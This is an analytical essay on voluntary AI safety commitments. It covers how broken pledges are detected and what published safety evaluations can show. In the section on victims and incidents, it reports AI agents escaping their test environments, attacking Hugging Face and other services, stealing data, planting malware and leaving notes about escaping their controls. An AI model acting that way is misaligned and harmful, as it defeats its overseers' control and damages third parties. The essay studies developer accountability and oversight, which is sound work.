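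Anthropic's main reason for replacing the old pledge was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also argued that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place. The new policy offered more disclosure, through published safety goals and regular risk reports, and so partly replaced a commitment to act with a commitment to publish.

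Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to press on. The new condition may not hold often, since Amodei himself wrote in November 2026 that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

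Anthropic has a fair answer to part of this. If a pause by one company would increase the danger, keeping the original pledge would have been a mistake, and admitting this openly is more honest than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. But outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a developer may withdraw whenever keeping it becomes expensive. A fine for breaking promises would not help, because the developer could avoid it by changing the text in time. Publishing each version with its date lets outsiders see the change but not prevent it.

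### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues systematically assessed whether 16 companies had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. The researchers counted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

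The average score was 52% in the conference proceedings abstract by Wang and colleagues (other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed later than the others and had less time to publish anything.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them.

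Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no models that generated either received the points automatically.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have an excellent programme for catching employees who might steal its weights but keep quiet about it to avoid helping a thief, and it would then score the same as a company with no programme. We therefore cannot tell how many of the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security broke their promises, if any did.

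Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They defend the method by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of compliance.

Awarded points can mislead, as zeros can. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and they can overstate or understate a company's conduct. The exception is the commitment to public reporting, which a company breaches by not publishing a report.

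The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, about a quarter, which the whole team then settled. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. It is hard to say, for instance, what would count as failing to "advance privacy". A judge or regulator trying to enforce the commitments would face the same difficulty, and a company's lawyers would argue for the least demanding reading.

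The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show a company has met it. Commitments should also fit the company, since a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a business that mostly uses other people's models. Finally, companies should report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions. The researchers praised the page as a way of communicating but did not treat it as proof of compliance.

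### The case for self-regulation

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The first White House commitments came more than two years before California enacted its law on frontier developers. If the government had waited for legislation, it would have had no agreed list of dangers to test for in the meantime.

Developers also understand their own systems better than regulators do. National Law Review observes that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete as the technology changes. The Accord avoids this by asking companies to design their own controls and have someone else check them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing, and that auditors may find flaws in a company's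 procedures before anyone is harmed. It also suggests that a public promise might give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act against a company that breaks it. It concedes that the Accord does not specify when the government may step in or what powers it would have.

Wang and colleagues criticize the White House commitments but also list advantages of the voluntary approach. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws. A company under a legal duty may instead concentrate on reducing its legal risk.

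Early promises can also serve as drafts for later laws. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments let policymakers see possible rules in action before legislating. Anthropic's 2023 policy supports this view. Other developers imitated it, the Seoul signatories agreed to publish their own frameworks, and some states have since written such frameworks into law. The Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

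Supporters can also point to occasions when a developer gave up something valuable without being forced to. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if safety progress by January was not good enough.

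Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Some coverage merged the two decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), applies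 them to pretraining.

A six-week delay is a substantial loss if rivals are only a few months behind. It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

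Verification is a bigger problem for this example. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. As indirect support, Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in the filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes that the company did postpone something.

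No promise required the delay, since Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. The episode suggests that a developer's leaders will sometimes hold back because of their own values or concern for the company's reputation, motives that a simple comparison of gains and fines leaves out, but it offers little evidence that written commitments cause restraint.

Amodei believes such restraint spreads through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this happens but argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices would be woefully inadequate even if everyone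 copied them.

Amodei does not think self-regulation is enough either. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for regulators with the power to block training or release. His company can set an example by showing restraint, but it cannot stop a competitor from going faster.

### An earlier test in the chemical industry

Other industries have a longer record of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later adopted Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that their trade association required its members to follow. In its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that did not comply.

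In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other companies in the industry. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members reduce pollution faster, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies with relatively poor environmental records were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

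Their explanation was opportunism. A company that joins such a programme benefits from its reputation whether or not it does what the programme requires, and if nobody punishes companies that do nothing, more will be tempted to join for the reputation alone. AI developers that sign a joint accord face the same temptation. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and journalists and researchers watch each of them far more closely than they would an ordinary chemical plant.

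Wang and colleagues did find that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. These results measure something different from the chemical industry's record, though they look more encouraging. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members on pollution itself, because American law has required many industrial plants since the 1980s to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals each year, and the government publishes the figures. Wang and colleagues had no equivalent data for AI, so they could compare companies only on what each had chosen to publish.

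## How broken commitments are detected

Nobody keeps a public register of broken AI safety promises like the one the American government keeps of toxic releases. Instead, people learn about breaches when they notice that a document is missing, compare two versions of a policy, or hear from an employee. Sometimes the victim of an accident finds out first, or a developer discovers the problem in its own records and admits it.

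These cases test the argument for publication. If outsiders can see only what developers publish, anyone should be able to notice within days that a developer has broken a promise to publish. Broken promises about testing, containment (keeping a model inside its test environment) or resources should surface only when an insider talks, a victim complains or the developer admits it.

### Missing and late documents

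Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point to three promises that covered such a report: the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct that Google accepted in October 2023, and the Seoul commitments. On 2 April, Google told them that a card was "forthcoming". Anyone who looked for the card could see that it was missing, so the reporters needed no inside source.

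The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation. Doshi said Google considered the release "experimental", had already run safety tests, and would publish a card when it launched the production version. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a simplified six-page document, while TIME reports that it had eight pages and only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also disclosed that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them.

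On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports, to name its outside testers, and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

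Google told TIME that it had given the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. Google had described the checks as part of its development process, so a reader could easily have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release.

The card's absence was obvious within days, but it took five months for the public to learn when the government testers got access. In April, Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about the institute, and it might never have answered them if journalists had stopped asking.

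None of the three promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, sets a deadline for the report, so Google did not clearly break them by publishing late. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the late card as a breach of the spirit of the commitments. It alleges an explicit breach only of the clause in which companies promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing risks. The second charge is stronger, because Google could answer the first by saying that it did publish the card, three weeks late, but its published reports did not disclose whether any government had tested the model.

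Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. OpenAI announced that it would publish no report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Because OpenAI had disclosed the omission itself, nobody had to detect it, and critics could dispute only whether the commitment applied to that model.

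xAI also missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. It published a draft that month consisting largely of placeholders, and a more complete version in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Because the Seoul promise had a date attached, anyone who opened the draft could see that xAI had not properly kept it.

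The August version contained an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that act as agents. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

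xAI appears to have broken a promise not to deploy a model, and outsiders could detect this without a whistleblower by comparing a published limit with a published score. The comparison exposed xAI's conduct because the rule was a number and the score was unfavourable. A company that expects this kind of embarrassment may write vaguer rules.

A February 2026 dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's model for difficult reasoning problems, is harder to judge. On 12 February Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

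Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations still applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new, unannounced model for those seven days.

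The inference is plausible but unproven, because more time to reason can raise a model's score considerably without any change to the model. Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate the update, since the wording Gallagher quotes does not require it to publish the results. But if she is right, the case weakens the idea that anyone can notice when a document is missing, because people can only look for a model card if they know there is a new model.

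### Comparing documents

Watchdogs also find changes that companies do not announce. The Midas Project records revisions to companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Because a company can replace the text on its website at any time, watchdogs save a dated copy of each policy and compare every new version with the last. They then have to judge whether a change in wording alters what the company must do.

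PauseAI used archived copies of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in this way. A copy from 17 April 2025 shows that Google's first version did not mention outside testing. A copy from 2 May includes the reference that Google added on 28 April. Without the earlier copy, a reader who found the card in May might have assumed the reference had always been there.

By comparing versions, an outsider could also find that Anthropic had dropped its original schedule for defining ASL-4. The company itself announced the end of its pledge to pause, so no watchdog had to discover it.

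The other technique is to compare a policy with what the company does. The Midas Project did this with xAI's honesty limit and with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it alleges OpenAI released without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. The technique can also work for promises unrelated to model cards. Transformer covered Zach Stein-Perlman's work on reward programmes in 2024. He objected that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, contrary to the White House commitments. Anyone can read the terms of such a programme, because the company has to tell outsiders what it will pay for.

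By reading documents closely, a watchdog can find that a company no longer promises to run a test, but not whether the company ran it while the promise was in force. Companies often answer that a watchdog has misread an ambiguous passage, and Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale. The watchdogs are also not neutral, since PauseAI campaigns for tighter control of AI and Gallagher uses her cases to argue for stricter standards. Their accounts are most useful when they link to the documents, so that readers can check the comparison.

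### Insiders

A published score does not show how rushed a test was. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, less than a year after promising the White House to test new models before release. In July the Washington Post reported that the company had rushed through the model's safety testing in one week. According to Transformer's summary of that report, an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower added. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

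This account doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its promise. The company did test the model, and the White House commitments set no minimum time for testing. A week might be enough for a model with few new abilities, if the testers already have their tools in place. But the whistleblower objects that OpenAI had fixed the launch date before it had the results. If so, the tests had little chance of changing the launch decision, and the possibility of changing it is much of the reason for promising tests. Only people inside the company could have noticed if the date was fixed first.

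Insiders also revealed that OpenAI had apparently broken a promise about resources. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

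Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety and saying it was committed to doing it. He did not address its 20% compute pledge.

OpenAI's pledge was unusually definite in giving a percentage, but it was vague about timing. OpenAI could have given the team little in the first year and much more later without breaking the promise. It could also have counted alignment research by other teams toward the percentage. To check whether the promise was kept, an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records of who used its chips and for what. Safety evaluations would not contain that information, so publishing every test result would not help outsiders judge this promise.

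This account took about ten months to reach the public, and the one about GPT-4o took about two. Both became public after people inside the company decided to talk, and neither came with records that would confirm or refute it. An employee may know only what happened to one team, and may have fallen out with the company. An anonymous charge can also be hard for the company to answer in detail. Leike's statement is more credible because he had led the work and made his criticism under his own name.

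Companies do not always disclose what their staff discover. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, but the public did not learn of this until after those tests had led to an attack on another company.

### Victims and incidents

The promise at stake in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's alleged assurance of strict control over its testing, which the California Attorney General cites in the complaint. The companies' own accounts make it possible to follow who noticed what:

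- Late May 2026: an OpenAI team saw models getting out of their test environment and onto the open internet.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- 4 July: an outage led OpenAI to investigate, and it found that its agents had compromised an internal system. It fixed the flaw by 6 July, believed that it had solved the problem, and resumed training, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.
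- 11 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face reached its height. Hugging Face detected it and stopped it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face told the public about the attack, but did not know who was behind it.
- 19 July: an internal tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and the company began to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI said so publicly.

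In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents. Its monitoring, which uses AI models to sort serious warnings from routine ones, had detected the attack. The company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it knew about its own role in the attack. It wrote as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to ask for help cancelling Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied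 that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but according to the California complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI's team found suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, but connected it with an attack on another company only after the exchange with Hugging Face, which had known about the break-in for a week by then.

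However, Hugging Face couldn't have exposed OpenAI on its own. A victim can see that someone has broken in, but may be unable to tell which developer's model did it, let alone what that developer had promised. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but the public learned who was responsible from OpenAI, ten days after the attack peaked. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the point when it argues that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, favours licensed outside verifiers, so Freedman and Hadfield have a stake in the argument.

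Other victims apparently noticed nothing. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its models had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of those services.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody detected the intrusions at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and reporting what it found, but it looked only because another company had suffered an embarrassing accident.

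OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In a 37-page technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

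OpenAI gave the two organisations about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which includes the attack but leaves out the escape in May, the alert in June and the outage on 4 July. The independent analysis therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, but little about when OpenAI's staff should have acted. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own report for information about the earlier warnings.

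Officials soon began to ask for more. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). By the end of the month, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Altman, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). California announced a formal investigation the same month and later issued its own subpoena (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*), then sued in November.

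OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, which relayed NBC News. If those figures are right, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures covered roughly a third of the cases. The unpublished cases may have been minor, but OpenAI made that judgment by itself until officials asked.

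On 16 September, while the inquiries were under way, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to go further, with a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would have been far more useful than test scores for learning about the escape in May. But they could also contain passwords, customers' data and working methods of attack, so companies would need to redact them first, and outsiders would have to trust the companies' choices about what to redact.

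### The breaches nobody has found

The known cases support much of the hypothesis. Reporters noticed Google's missing model card within about a week, and anyone could see at the deadline that xAI's framework was unfinished. Insiders revealed the hurried testing of GPT-4o and the missing computing power. A victim revealed OpenAI's broken containment, and a search of old records revealed Anthropic's.

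Two of the cases show that promises to publish are not always easier to check than promises about conduct. xAI's promise concerned deployment, yet published figures alone showed that it had released a model that scored above the company's own limit. And if the Midas Project is right about Deep Think, Google had a frontier model in public use for a week before anyone could be sure that a model card was missing. Promises to publish are easy to check when a public event, such as a launch or a deadline, marks when publication is due, while promises about conduct become easier to check when a developer publishes both a precise rule and the result it applies to.

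Even so, the list cannot show how often developers break their promises, because it contains only the breaches that were detected. Suppose developers broke 10 promises to publish and 40 promises about testing, and outsiders detected 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The list would contain 9 broken promises to publish and 4 about testing. A reader would conclude that developers are more careful about testing than about publishing, when the opposite was true. These numbers are invented, but some such distortion is almost certain if testing is harder to observe.

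The delays are misleading for the same reason. Outsiders learned about GPT-4o's hurried testing after two months, but the delay for any similar 2024 case that remains unreported is still growing. The average delay for known cases must therefore be shorter than the average for all cases would be if the undetected ones eventually came out.

Attention to broken commitments is also uneven. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI in the UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies but had focused on Google because its AI division has its headquarters in London. A smaller developer with no local campaigners and few journalists watching could miss the same deadline with much less trouble.

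A biased judgement may be the hardest breach to detect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. A developer that did give in to such pressure would still publish its card on time, report a test that it had really run, and conclude that the model was below the threshold. The staff involved might sincerely believe that conclusion, so perhaps no employee would see anything to report. No document would be missing, and nobody would be harmed until something went wrong.

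The table covers both clear breaches and disputed ones.

| Kind of promise | Case | How the breach or alleged breach came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new model | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reporters saw that the card was missing | About a week |
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | xAI | Anyone could see that the draft was unfinished | No delay |
| Explain how governments take part in testing | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google answered a journalist's questions | Five months |
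| Evaluate a model again after a large improvement | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | A watchdog compared a published score with the safety framework | About a week |
| Withhold a model that exceeds a risk limit | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | A watchdog compared a published score with the limit | Not known |
| Define the next safety level on schedule | Anthropic, ASL-4 | A journalist compared versions of the policy | Not known |
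| Test a model properly before release | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Insiders spoke to a newspaper | Two months |
| Give safety research a share of computing power | OpenAI, the 20% pledge | A departing leader and other insiders spoke out | Ten months |
| Keep models contained during testing | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | The victim detected the attack, and OpenAI later admitted responsibility | Ten days from the height of the attack |
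| Keep models contained during testing | Anthropic, three outside companies | Anthropic searched its own records | Months |

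## What a published evaluation can and cannot show

Readers have to decide what a published result proves, even when the developer published it on time and ran the test it reports. Many models have no published results.

### How much developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counted 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine of those 31, or about one in 95 of all releases, the result appeared at or before launch.

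A model with no published result may still have been tested. CAICT, a state-affiliated institute in China, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Some of the developers without published results may therefore be like Alder, the imagined company that runs its tests and publishes nothing.

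For American companies, the closest evidence is a measure of their general openness. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last. Some of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index also gives points for openness about things like the resources used to build a model, so a high score does not mean a company publishes good safety evaluations.

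The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) looks at safety more directly. It found that more companies were testing for severe risks than before, and that xAI and China's Z.ai had begun to share more about how they assess these risks. Its reviewers still judged that the tests covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that the companies' outside reviewers were not truly independent. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it probably marks strictly.

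### From a score to a safety claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a virology test and concludes that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Before accepting this, a reader needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get a good performance from it, and what score would have counted as dangerous. The reader also needs to know whether anyone else could repeat the test.

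Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how much of this information developers had disclosed in their reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reports with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently before all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

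Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary in part or in full, but none came close to that on any single test. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusions.

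Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports then available, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the system cards of late 2026 may well score higher.

The model version matters because developers keep changing models after testing them. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and that it then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Any jailbreak score from before the adjustment is for a model that customers will never use. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers state what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model.

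The version of a test can also affect what a published score shows. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on the test. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but few readers would have known that the easier one might hide an improvement.

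### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. They can give the model better tools, clearer instructions, more time or more attempts. If they make little effort, the model looks less capable than it is, and a patient criminal may later fix problems the testers left alone.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, 2025) includes an example from Meta, which ran hacking tests on one of its models and concluded that the model had no dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not given the company good reason to conclude this.

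Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of a model's ability to do AI research, allowing one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. The score for several attempts is more useful when the user can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not.

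Anthropic also reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an outside tester, had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same set. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, but AI Lab Watch objects that the company did not explain why. Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked, because companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation can cause very large errors, but not how often it does.

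Reed and colleagues suggest that when details of elicitation are too sensitive to publish, the developer should give them in full to an independent body, which could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

### What no successes in 60 attempts proves

Suppose a model attempts 60 break-ins and fails every time. The developer can truthfully report a success rate of 0%, but the model's underlying rate may be higher. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 60 in about one in 22 such evaluations (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

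Statisticians describe this uncertainty with an upper bound. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which a run of failures this long would have a probability of exactly 5%. For *n* failures and no successes, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3 divided by *n* once *n* is larger than about 30. For 60 failures the bound is 4.9%.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
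|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 4.9% success rate is reassuring depends on how often an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the true rate were 1%, the chance would be 63%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test tasks resemble the real ones. It also applies only to the tools and instructions the testers used. If a second team gave the model better tools and it succeeded 20 times out of 60, both teams' results would be correct. Even if the first team had recorded 3,000 failures instead of 60, it would not have learned how the model performs with better tools. Changing the test can matter as much when evaluating behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found misconduct in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's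 own test had missed.

### Thresholds

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its evidence for o3 included four written tests. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered it nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI may have had good grounds for deciding that o3 was still below the threshold, but, as AI Lab Watch points out, OpenAI did not explain them or say what result would have changed its mind.

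Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological tests, but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The virology comparison is skewed in Gemini's favor because the experts took the harder version of the test. Good answers to written questions also do not prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Even so, Google's chart alone showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it was performing at about the level of an expert.

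Anthropic published thresholds for many of its individual tests but, according to AI Lab Watch, mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic considered one biology benchmark too easy to rule out danger any longer. Its report on Claude 4 cited scores below the threshold on the same benchmark without mentioning that earlier judgement.

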